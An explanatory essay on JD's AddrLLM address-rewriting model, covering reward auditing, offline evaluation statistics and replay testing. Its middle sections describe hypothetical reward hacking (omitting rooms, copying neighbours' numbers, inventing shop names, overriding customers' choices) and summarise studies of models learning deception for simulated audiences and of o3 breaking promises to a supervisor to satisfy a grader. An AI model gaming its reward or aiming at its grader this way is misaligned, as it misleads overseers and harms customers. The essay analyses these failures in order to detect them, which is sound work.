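The unweighted records give an average of 480/1,200, or 40 per cent, which is too high because city addresses are over-represented. Inverse weighting divides each record by its chance of being recorded:

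average = Σ(zᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if the model repaired the address and 0 if it did not, and πᵢ is the recording rate. A city record counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a village record 1/0.4 = 2.5 times, so the weighted average is 700/2,000, which is the correct 35 per cent. The company needs to know only the ratio between the rates, since weights of 1 and 2 give the same answer.

JD could use such weights in training as well, by letting each village record change the model twice as much as a city record.

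The correction works only if the recorded deliveries in each group resemble the unrecorded ones. Suppose instead that half of the village addresses are easy, with 36 per cent repaired and 70 per cent recorded, and the other half are hard, with 4 per cent repaired and 10 per cent recorded. Villages as a whole still have a 20 per cent repair rate and a 40 per cent recording rate. But 128 of the 400 village records show a repair, so the unweighted average is 44 per cent and the weighted one is 41 per cent, which leaves most of the error uncorrected.

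If the company can tell easy village addresses from hard ones, it can weight them separately and recover the figure of 35 per cent. Each hard record then counts ten times, and the result for 500 deliveries depends on 50 records. Only two of those records show a repair, so chance has a large influence on the result.

Weighting cannot help a group that has no records, such as addresses where every delivery fails. It also increases the harm from false records, because a wrong position in a village counts twice as much as one in a city.

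A perfect correction removes the systematic error from the average, but the model still repairs 50 per cent of city addresses and 20 per cent of village ones.

### An audit of the reward

A company could check a reward like AddrLLM's in four steps, ideally before training and again whenever it changes the geocoder.

1. Run round-trip tests on delivery positions from every region. Padilla suggests an automatic alarm when the median distance exceeds 50 metres or any result is more than 2 km off. For parcels, a more useful check is whether the returned position is still in the same station's area. The company should count positions without an address separately, because they would otherwise drop out of the results.

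2. Compare repeated records of the same address, which can reveal errors that a round trip misses. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026) does this with duplicate police reports from Los Angeles, where one copy already had coordinates and the other needed geocoding. For numbered addresses, the US Census Bureau's geocoder came within 100 metres of the stored point 94 per cent of the time. The study could not check street intersections, which made up 18.1 per cent of geocoded points in the years that relied on geocoding. A delivery company could compare the positions that different couriers report for one address.

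3. Check samples of deliveries by hand, including failed ones. In Lynchburg, the USPS Office of Inspector General picked 30 undelivered parcels from carriers' workstations before the carriers arrived. Sixteen had improper scans, and in 13 of these cases a carrier had recorded a failed attempt between 0.3 and 5.8 km from the address. The auditors chose this post office largely because of its many customer inquiries, so the rate is not typical. A company should draw its sample at random, call the customers and look at the couriers' GPS tracks. It also needs a sample of parcels marked as delivered, because those positions go into the reward. Thirty parcels are too few to find rare errors. If 2 per cent of records are false, a sample of 30 contains none more than half the time.

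4. Report results by region and address type. In Bayamón, HERE found a civic address for 80.5 per cent of all positions, but the rate was 94.1 per cent in urban areas and 71.9 per cent in rural ones. For AddrLLM, the breakdown should cover the correction rate, robustness and station accuracy for each of the five error types, in cities and in the countryside. With 400 addresses in each of the ten groups, the margin of error for a percentage is at most about 5 points. That takes 4,000 addresses, far fewer than the number of parcels JD re-routes each day.

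When one group does badly, the earlier steps help to find the cause. Long round-trip distances suggest a problem with the geocoder, and JD could lower the weight of the distance score for that group until it fixes the map data. If the manual sample turns up false positions, JD should remove those records before training. If neither check finds a problem, the model probably needs more examples of that kind of address.

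## Finding where the proxy distorts the model's behaviour

Even with accurate delivery records and a reliable geocoder, AddrLLM's reward is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the wanted result. JD wants each parcel to reach the right station and then the right door, while the reward measures distances and text similarity. A higher reward usually means better delivery, but training raises the reward wherever it can, even where this doesn't improve delivery.

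Researchers first documented such failures in simpler systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease (Zech and colleagues, 2018). In a video game, an agent ran to the right through the level instead of going for the coin that earned its reward (Langosco and colleagues, 2022). Both systems did well in training, where the shortcut and the goal led to the same behaviour. Institutions make the same mistake. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that using healthcare spending as a measure of medical need led to racial disparities in care.

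Reinforcement learning makes a flawed proxy more dangerous because it searches for whatever scores highest. The effect of a flaw depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. If the flaw gives the worse of two rewrites a lead of 0.05, the formula for the ideal model multiplies that rewrite's odds by 1.05 when β is 1, by 1.65 when β is 0.1, and by 148 when β is 0.01. Lowering β can therefore make a flaw that hardly mattered appear regularly in the rewrites. AdLlama's developers saw this problem when the ads became repetitive while the reward was still rising.

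### Rewrites that score well and still go wrong

The published reward could cause the following failures, though Yang and colleagues do not report any of them. Each would leave traces that JD could look for.

The distance score matches the goal least well near a station boundary. A rewrite that geocodes to a point 80 m from the handover but across the boundary gets the full distance score, even though it sends the parcel to the wrong station. A rewrite that geocodes to a point 900 m away but inside the right area gets only 0.2, even though it causes no re-routing. After weighting, the rewrite that misroutes the parcel gets 0.48 more reward than the one that doesn't.

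Yang and colleagues publish only separate totals for distance and station, so JD would have to tabulate the two together to find the addresses where they disagree. AddrLLM placed 94.3 per cent of the test addresses in the right station's area and 92.7 per cent within 500 m of the handover. At least 1.6 per cent were therefore in the right area but more than 500 m from the handover, which gives a distance score below 0.6. The totals don't show how many were close to the handover but in the wrong station's area.

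Alignment raised both the share of addresses within 300 m, by 5.9 percentage points, and station accuracy, by 5.5. If it had improved distance at the expense of dispatch, distance accuracy would have risen much more than station accuracy. The boundary problem is probably closer to noise than to distortion, because a rewriter seldom has to choose between two plausible addresses on opposite sides of a boundary.

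Other failures involve the text that a courier needs. Suppose a customer types a correct address with a room number and some irrelevant words, and JD's geocoder places the cleaned-up address 180 m from the handover point. The table compares the cleaned-up address with three flawed rewrites, using invented similarities and distances.

| Rewrite | Similarity to the original | Similarity to the delivery-point address | Distance | Reward |
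|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the room | 0.92 | 0.86 | 180 m | 0.908 |
| Room number missing | 0.88 | 0.90 | 60 m | 0.956 |
| Neighbour's house number | 0.89 | 0.88 | 40 m | 0.954 |
| Parcel locker instead of the door | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 m | 0.940 |

All three flawed rewrites score higher than the correct one. If the geocoder had placed the correct rewrite within 100 m, it would also earn 0.956, the same as the version without the room. The rewards for these rewrites differ little, so small quirks of the geocoder could determine which kind the model learns to write.

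#### Missing rooms and convenient names

Leaving the room out of the rewritten address makes it a little less similar to the customer's text. But it becomes more similar to the delivery-point address if the reverse geocoder returns only a building, and the geocoder may handle the shorter text better. The parcel still arrives at the right station, but the courier then has to call the customer or guess the room.

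If this failure occurred, the share of rewrites that keep the floor and room the customer typed would fall during training. In live use, it might lead to more phone calls and failed first delivery attempts at large buildings. Yang and colleagues' closest measure is the hit rate, the share of address components that match a reference address. Alignment raised it from 83.8 to 89.7 per cent, which is evidence against widespread damage. However, the hit rate pools all levels of the address. If an address has ten components, losing the room in one rewrite out of ten lowers the hit rate by only one percentage point.

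A model can also exploit the geocoder's errors by writing something false. If the geocoder misplaces a correct address by more than a kilometre, the model could gain up to 0.6 by naming a nearby shop that the geocoder places properly. The parcel would go to the right station with the wrong destination in its address. JD could detect this by checking whether rewrites that move closer to the handover on its own geocoder also do so on a different one.

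#### Copying a neighbour

AddrLLM's prompt contains ten retrieved addresses, which are often close to the right one. An address with a neighbour's house number gets the full distance score if it is within 100 m of the handover, and both text scores stay high because the road and estate are correct.

A model can learn to copy suggested answers even when copying a wrong one earns no reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied between runs, from 10 to 90 per cent. In runs where at least half were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

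Agreeing with the suggestion had often coincided with a correct answer, so training made agreement more likely. Soubki and colleagues describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. Let s be 1 if an output shows a trait, such as copying, and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The share of outputs with the trait then changes by

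Cov(ω, s) = mean(ωs) − mean(ω) × mean(s)

Suppose 40 per cent of rewrites copy something from a neighbour, and one training step makes those rewrites 1.1 times as likely on average. The mean of ω is always 1, so the share rises by 0.4 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.04, to 44 per cent. The equation gives the same result whether copying caused the extra reward or merely occurred alongside something that did. A trait that appears in no output cannot become more common this way.

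AddrLLM has a stronger incentive to copy than the arithmetic model, because a neighbour's house number earns nearly the full reward even when it is wrong. But the customer's own text usually contains the right number, which is just as easy to copy.

JD could adapt a test from Soubki and colleagues, who asked a model each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time. For addresses, the model would rewrite the same text twice, with a different list of neighbours each time. If the house number changes with the list, the model is copying from the list.

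#### Overriding the customer

The handover point may not be where the customer wanted the parcel. JD's address hierarchy includes parcel lockers. If couriers often leave parcels in a locker downstairs, the model could learn to add the locker to the addresses of customers who asked for delivery to the door, and the distance and dispatch figures would still look excellent.

This failure would be hard to see in delivery records, because the records contain the same mistake. It would instead appear as a rising share of rewrites that add a locker, shop or gate the customer never mentioned. JD could then ask some of those customers whether the new address is what they meant.

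### Models trained on simulated audiences

Some proxies reward deception directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty characters played by GPT-4o mini then commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred.

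In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose. Their text feedback method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The harm in the table is product misrepresentation for the sales task, and disinformation for the election and social media tasks. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the trained model won, so 50 per cent means no improvement.

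| Task | Model | Training | Win rate | Harm before | Harm after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
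| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |
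| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The clearest harm is Qwen's disinformation on social media. With text feedback, it rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, and three runs of the check agreed closely. One post about a bombing in Quetta reported 80 deaths, while the news article reported at least 78.

Llama's rate of disinformation started at nearly five times Qwen's and fell under both methods, while its posts became more popular. Competing for an audience therefore does not always make a model less truthful.

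The abstract overstates how closely gains and harms are linked. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception from text feedback. For Llama with rejection fine-tuning, deception rose by 5.7 per cent. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes, from Llama with text feedback, with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures come from a single training run. The "increase in sales" is also a win rate of 56.3 per cent, or 6.3 points above an even split.

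The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches out of 1,024 and may be chance. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those runs it flagged the same share, 2.54 per cent, before and after training. The average rose because in the other run it flagged 1.76 per cent for the untrained model and 2.73 per cent for the trained one.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar details instead of biographies. The trained models again won more comparisons. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0 per cent on average and populist rhetoric by 19.3 per cent, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7 per cent. Across all the measures, harm decreased in 7 of the 20 results for this audience.

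The sales gain also appeared with real people, who preferred the descriptions from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). They chose between descriptions and did not buy or use the products. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise false claims because they can draw on outside knowledge.

#### What carries over to addresses

A sales model can raise its score by deceiving the buyer. Delivery coordinates are a safer target than an audience's approval because rewriting an address cannot change them.

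But a model can exploit errors in JD's geocoder, much as the sales models could exploit a simulated buyer's ignorance. The potential harm is smaller because an address is short and usually has one correct form. It can also be harder to notice, because a wrong house number looks as plausible as the right one.

### Models that aim at the grader

So far, the model only has to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A more capable model may work out the grader's criteria and aim for them directly. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research call this reward-seeking, and measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

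A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

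They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though not equally in every test.

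Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in tests increased its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 points to 86.

The result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This one-person course project is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seeking, but it tested a different model, so it does not contradict the finding about o3.

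Researchers are trying to explain when such behaviour spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because aiming for the grader's approval works in many tasks where a trick learned for one task may not.

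If that is right, AddrLLM is unlikely to be a reward-seeker, because its reinforcement learning covered one task, with short outputs and no written reasoning. The risk would be greater if JD replaced Baichuan-7B with a current reasoning model that had already gone through varied reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues show a late version of o3 ignoring a user's request for an odd number because the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A company using such a model should keep any description of the reward out of the prompt and test whether the rewrites change when the prompt mentions a grader.

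### Limiting the damage

The KL penalty works best against flaws that raise the reward only slightly. In the table of flawed rewrites, omitting the room scores 0.048 higher than the correct rewrite. If these were the only two options and the starting model omitted the room 1 per cent of the time, the ideal model would omit it 1.6 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, and 55 per cent of the time with β at 0.01. With β at 0.1, the model would still learn to correct the nested head-office address, where the correct rewrite leads by 0.61.

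A well-chosen weight can therefore block the shortcut and allow the repair. But the penalty depends only on how far the model's probabilities move, not on whether the change is honest. A false shop name that gets round a geocoder error can gain up to 0.6, about as much as a real repair, so the penalty doesn't prevent it. The penalty may also reduce performance. El and Zou cite Kaczér and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty reduced harmful side effects of fine-tuning but made the model worse at its task.

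JD could also give more weight to similarity with the customer's text. If the weights on the other two scores keep their ratio of one to three, this weight has to rise from 0.2 to about 0.64 before the correct rewrite scores higher than the one without a room. At that weight, the correct nested rewrite outscores the unchanged address by only 0.22 instead of 0.61, so repairing an address earns much less reward. Even then, BERT's similarity score would probably change very little if the model wrote room 602 as 603.

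#### When one correction causes another problem

A penalty aimed at one flaw can push the model towards a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop in accuracy on open-ended questions.

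AdLlama's length penalty could have had a similar side effect. Penalizing address rewrites for missing room numbers might produce rewrites that keep the room number but omit the building's name or the eastern door.

Lamparth and colleagues explain why ordinary tests miss this. Developers usually test a corrected reward on a fixed collection of outputs, but the trained model writes new ones. They prove that testers cannot tell from scores on the fixed collection whether a correction succeeded or moved the problem elsewhere, even if they know the true quality of every output. They also reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to tell. They recommend using the new reward to train models or select outputs, starting from at least two different models, and measuring several features of the results. Their full training demonstration covers only one language model and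 one reward model, so it does not show how often corrections move the problem elsewhere.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adjusts preference training for annotators' biases. In its data set, simulated annotators favoured answers signed with certain names, which signalled both gender and race. When the method corrected for only one of these attributes, the trained model kept the bias on the other and part of the bias being corrected. A developer therefore has to know about every bias that matters and correct for all of them.

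Gaebler and colleagues try to make the list of criteria as complete as possible. They turned the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A developer can change the weight of one criterion and see what else changes. In their tests, shifting a model's political lean had little effect on how harmful its answers were, but rewarding helpfulness more strongly made them more harmful.

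JD could similarly score the district, road, house number and room separately, instead of using one similarity score for the whole text. Gaebler and colleagues trained their model fairly gently, though, by fine-tuning on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and they acknowledge that models can exploit such criteria under optimisation. Scores for address components would be harder to exploit than a judgement of helpfulness, because software can compare a room number exactly.

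#### Rules, labels and early stopping

A fixed rule can protect details that carry little weight in the reward. Software could extract the house, building, floor and room numbers from the customer's text and reject any rewrite that changes or omits one. JD would then dispatch the parcel using the original address or refer the address to a person.

The rule has exceptions. A nested address may contain two house numbers, one of which must be removed, and a customer may have typed the wrong number. Parsing is also least reliable for abnormal addresses, which matter most here. Numbers followed by words for "floor" or "room" are easier to find than a misspelt building name, so the rule should cover those numbers first.

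Applying the rule after training is safer than building it into the reward. A model rewarded for following the rule could learn to satisfy it in useless ways, such as keeping the room number but attaching it to the neighbour's building. If the rule only filters finished rewrites, training puts no pressure on the model to get round it.

JD can avoid much of the problem by using the rewrite only to choose the station and leaving the customer's text on the label. A rewrite that omits the room or gives a neighbour's house number then does no harm as long as the parcel reaches the right station. The courier still has to deal with the customer's errors, but can often understand an address that the geocoder can't locate. Yang and colleagues do not specify which version the couriers read.

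Early stopping gives the model less time to learn to exploit flaws in the reward. JD would save a copy of the model at regular intervals, test each copy on something the reward does not measure, and keep the best one. Testing 500,000 addresses took 0.4 hours, so frequent tests would add little time to training.

Station accuracy relies on the same geocoder as the reward, so using it alone for this test would miss rewrites that exploit the geocoder's errors. JD should also have people check some of the rewrites, and should count how often each copy of the model omits the room number. With 2,000 addresses that contain a room number, an omission rate of 1 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the omission rate increases while the reward is still rising, JD should go back to an earlier copy.

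## Evaluating the model offline

An offline test runs the model on old parcels whose destinations JD already knows, so a bad rewrite can't delay a delivery. Yang and colleagues used 500,000 addresses that were not in the training data. JD's existing location service had sent 450,000 of them to the right delivery station and 50,000 to the wrong one.

In this test, an address counts as abnormal if the existing service misrouted it. The service therefore scores exactly 90 per cent for station accuracy, 100 per cent for robustness and 0 per cent for correction. These figures follow from the choice of addresses, so they do not measure how good the service is.

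The test program rewrites each address with each system, passes the result to JD's geocoder and checks whether the location is in the area of the station that delivered the parcel. Robustness is the share of the 450,000 correct addresses that stay correct, and the correction rate is the share of the 50,000 abnormal ones that become correct. The last two columns show these percentages as approximate numbers of addresses.

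| System | Station accuracy | Robustness | Correction rate | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing service, no rewriting | 90.0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| AddrLLM | 94.3% | 99.9% | 43.9% | 21,950 | 450 |
| AddrLLM built on Qwen-7B | 93.8% | 99.6% | 41.4% | 20,700 | 1,800 |
| G2PTL, fine-tuned | 87.2% | 94.7% | 19.7% | 9,850 | 23,850 |
| Baichuan-7B, prompted | 79.8% | 87.5% | 10.2% | 5,100 | 56,250 |
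| Qwen-7B, prompted | 79.1% | 86.9% | 8.4% | 4,200 | 58,950 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 64.3% | 71.2% | 2.3% | 1,150 | 129,600 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 62.1% | 68.8% | 1.8% | 900 | 140,400 |

AddrLLM's correction rate is 24.2 percentage points higher than that of G2PTL, the best earlier model. But G2PTL damages more than twice as many addresses as it repairs. Only the two versions of AddrLLM do better than leaving every address unchanged, so the existing service is the relevant baseline.

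A separate test covers 500,000 addresses that lack an administrative region. AddrLLM tried to complete 91.8 per cent of them and got 90.3 per cent of the full set right, so about 98 per cent of its attempts were correct. The 91.8 per cent figure means little by itself, because a program that added words to every address would score 100 per cent.

### Where the 43 per cent comes from

Yang and colleagues' best-known result is a 43 per cent reduction in re-routing. It follows from the test's mix of addresses:

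0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.439 = 0.943

Station errors fall from 10.0 to 5.7 per cent of all addresses, a reduction of 43 per cent. This figure comes from the offline experiments, as the conclusion makes clear, although it appears in the abstract just after a mention of the live deployment.

The same sum reproduces the published station accuracy of all twelve systems and variants to within rounding, so station accuracy adds no information beyond robustness, the correction rate and the 90/10 mix.

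### Removing one part at a time

Yang and colleagues also tested AddrLLM with parts removed.

| Version | Station accuracy | Robustness | Correction rate | Repaired minus damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.3% | 99.9% | 43.9% | +21,500 |
| Without objective alignment | 88.8% | 96.2% | 21.8% | −6,200 |
| Without retrieval | 87.5% | 93.5% | 33.5% | −12,500 |
| Without fine-tuning | 84.5% | 91.2% | 24.6% | −27,300 |
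| Retrieval only | 81.8% | 89.2% | 14.9% | −41,150 |

Without objective alignment, the model repairs half as many addresses and damages 38 times as many, so JD would be better off with no model. Alignment adds about 11,000 repairs and prevents about 16,600 errors, so the improvement in robustness accounts for more of the difference than the doubled correction rate.

Removing fine-tuning hurts robustness most, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the many fine-tuning examples that need no change. The correction rate is still slightly higher without fine-tuning than without alignment, so the model can learn some repairs from the reward alone.

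Removing retrieval lowers correction by 10.4 points and robustness by 6.4. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the model without the ten nearby addresses or only left them out of the prompt during the test. If they did not retrain it, part of the drop could come from testing the model with a prompt unlike those used in alignment.

Removing alignment, fine-tuning and retrieval separately lowers the correction rate by 22.1, 19.3 and 10.4 points. These drops total 51.8 points, more than the full model's rate of 43.9 per cent, so they can't be treated as each part's share of that rate. The parts depend on one another. Retrieval, for example, adds only 4.7 points to an untrained Baichuan-7B, less than half of the 10.4 it adds to the trained model.

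Yang and colleagues also average all eight measures into one score. The version without alignment scores 79.6, ahead of G2PTL's 74.6, even though it would misroute more parcels than the existing service.

### The same model on ordinary traffic

One address in ten is abnormal in the test. The share in real traffic is much lower, which gives the model fewer addresses to repair and more to damage. If a is the abnormal share, R the robustness and C the correction rate, the model changes the share of correctly dispatched parcels by

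gain = a × C − (1 − a) × (1 − R)

The gain is zero when

a = (1 − R) / (1 − R + C)

For AddrLLM, the threshold is 0.001 / 0.440, or about 0.23 per cent. Below that share, the model misroutes more parcels than it saves. Without objective alignment, the threshold is 0.038 / 0.256, or about 15 per cent. It is just under 1 per cent for the Qwen version and 21 per cent for G2PTL.

Dividing the gain by a gives the relative change in misrouted parcels:

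| Abnormal share | AddrLLM | Without objective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −44% | −7% |
| 10% (the test) | −43% | +12% |
| 1% | −34% | +354% |
| 0.2% | +6% | +1,874% |

The threshold for AddrLLM depends heavily on how its published robustness was rounded. The 99.9 per cent figure could be anything from 99.85 to 99.95 per cent, which gives a threshold from 0.34 to 0.11 per cent.

JD's share may well lie in that range, though Yang and colleagues do not give the total volume behind its 25,000 re-routings a day. Hong and colleagues use an e-commerce company with 15 million daily orders as an example. At that volume, 25,000 parcels would be 0.17 per cent, and AddrLLM would repair about 11,000 addresses a day and damage about 15,000. With a robustness of 99.95 per cent it would damage only 7,500, fewer than it repaired, and with 99.85 per cent it would damage 22,500. Reporting robustness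 to one more decimal place would have largely settled whether AddrLLM repairs more addresses than it damages, and the test set is big enough to allow that precision.

The formula also gives a repair and a new error equal weight. If damaging a good address costs three times as much as a repair saves, replacing 1 − R with 3 × (1 − R) raises the threshold to 0.68 per cent. A higher cost is plausible, since the customer typed a correct address and the parcel would have arrived on time without the model.

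JD avoids most of this problem in live use by calling the model only for addresses that a detector has flagged, so the relevant figure is the share of flagged addresses that really are abnormal.

Hong and colleagues tested their detector on 98,600 normal and 1,400 abnormal addresses, which is close to the natural mix they had found. A test with equal numbers of each would have made it look almost interchangeable with FastText, a simple text classifier. The chance that a random abnormal address gets a higher score than a random normal one was 99.3 per cent for their detector and 98.1 per cent for FastText. But only 24.2 per cent of the addresses that FastText flagged were abnormal, compared with 92 per cent of those flagged by their detector.

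### How fair is the comparison?

Baichuan-7B and Qwen-7B received instructions but no training for the task, so their weaker results are unsurprising. BART, BERT and G2PTL were fine-tuned on the rewriting examples, but without retrieved addresses or alignment. AddrLLM's lead over G2PTL therefore combines the effects of a larger model, additional training data, retrieval and alignment.

The ablations suggest that the larger model adds little by itself. Without alignment, AddrLLM corrects 21.8 per cent of abnormal addresses, only 2.1 points more than G2PTL, even though AddrLLM has retrieval and G2PTL does not. Nobody has tested whether G2PTL would improve as much as AddrLLM if JD trained it on the same reward. If it did, JD could use a much smaller and cheaper model.

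#### The shared geocoder

The test uses the same geocoder and the same kind of delivery coordinates as the reward. A measure that influenced a model's training no longer gives an unbiased evaluation of its output, a problem that *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), a study of machine translation, calls metric interference. The usual remedy is to evaluate with a different measure, but the study finds that this can also fail if the two measures have the same biases.

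Station accuracy, distance accuracy, robustness and the correction rate all depend on JD's geocoder. Hit rate seems more independent, though not fully, because the upper levels of its reference addresses come from JD's reverse geocoder, which also supplies part of the reward.

The results are therefore a good guide to dispatch but weaker evidence that the rewritten addresses are correct. Testing with a second geocoder would help, as long as JD looks at whether rewriting improves that geocoder's results and ignores its absolute scores, because accuracy varies widely between geocoders. When Gaere and von Wangenheim tested twelve geocoders on the same 1,000 addresses, the share placed in the right map cell ranged from 55.6 to 88.3 per cent.

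Baidu Maps and Tencent Maps are obvious candidates for a second geocoder in China. In *ReaGeo*'s tests around Beijing, they placed 90.1 and 93.7 per cent of urban addresses within 500 m of the correct location, but only 69.4 and 71.9 per cent of rural ones. In the countryside, a disagreement with JD's geocoder would often be due to an error by the second geocoder, and someone would have to check it by hand.

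#### Margins of error

Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the addresses were independent, the intervals would be narrow, at about 0.4 percentage points either side of the 43.9 per cent correction rate and 0.01 points either side of the 99.9 per cent robustness, assuming the latter is exactly 99.90.

Addresses are not independent, though. If the model learns the alias of one housing estate, it can repair every address there, and if it gets the alias wrong, it fails on all of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out a correction by Miller (2024) for such clusters:

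SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of addresses, sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. The sum covers every ordered pair of different addresses from the same cluster. If addresses in an estate tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

In an extreme case, where addresses come in clusters of nine that always share the same result, the standard error triples. The margin for the correction rate would rise to about 1.3 points, still small beside the 22-point gain from alignment. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluating language models, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can in practice be more than three times the naive ones.

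Clustering matters more for the break-even share. Tripling the margin for robustness gives a range of about 99.87 to 99.93 per cent, which puts the break-even share between 0.16 and 0.29 per cent.

Systems tested on the same addresses should also be compared address by address, so that addresses that are easy for both systems or hard for both drop out of the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this paired analysis was several times more powerful than comparing averages.

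Hong and colleagues used the same idea to save labour when they compared their detector with the one already in use. They ran both on 300,000 addresses, found 1,750 on which the two disagreed, and had people label 600 of these. The new detector was right in 522 cases and the old one in 72. The remaining six are unexplained, since one of two opposite answers should be right. Hong and colleagues report 87 per cent accuracy against 12 per cent, but these figures apply only to the disagreements. Across all 300,000 addresses, the new detector is more accurate by about 0.4 percentage points.

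Confidence intervals would still leave out the variation between training runs of the same version. Yang and colleagues report a single result for each version, so readers can't estimate this variation. It could account for part of the 2.5-point difference between the Baichuan and Qwen versions.

### When JD can replay old parcels

All these tests rely on replay, which means running old addresses through a new model. This works because the location of the customer's door doesn't depend on what the model writes. One delivery record is therefore enough to score any number of rewrites, including ones no earlier system produced.

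Replay requires that the handover position not depend on how JD dispatched the parcel. If a customer gave up waiting and collected a misrouted parcel from the wrong station, that station would become the target, and a correct rewrite would count as an error.

JD must also use one version of the geocoder and one set of station areas throughout. If JD has redrawn a boundary since the delivery, it should look up which station now serves the handover point.

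The retrieval database is a less obvious problem. In Hong and colleagues' geocoding system, an address and its coordinates enter the database once a user confirms the location. A replay with today's database could therefore retrieve the address that the model is supposed to repair, along with others that were not available at the time. Yang and colleagues kept the test addresses out of the training data but do not mention removing them from the retrieval database. The safest option is to use a copy of the database from before the test parcels were sent.

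Finally, replay shows only where the software would have sent the parcel. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out when a substitute measure can reveal the effect on the real outcome. The paper is about language models that stand in for human participants in experiments, but the conditions come from older work on substitute outcomes and apply here too. The change must affect the real outcome only through the substitute, and the relationship between the substitute and the real outcome must be the same in the test as in the population of interest.

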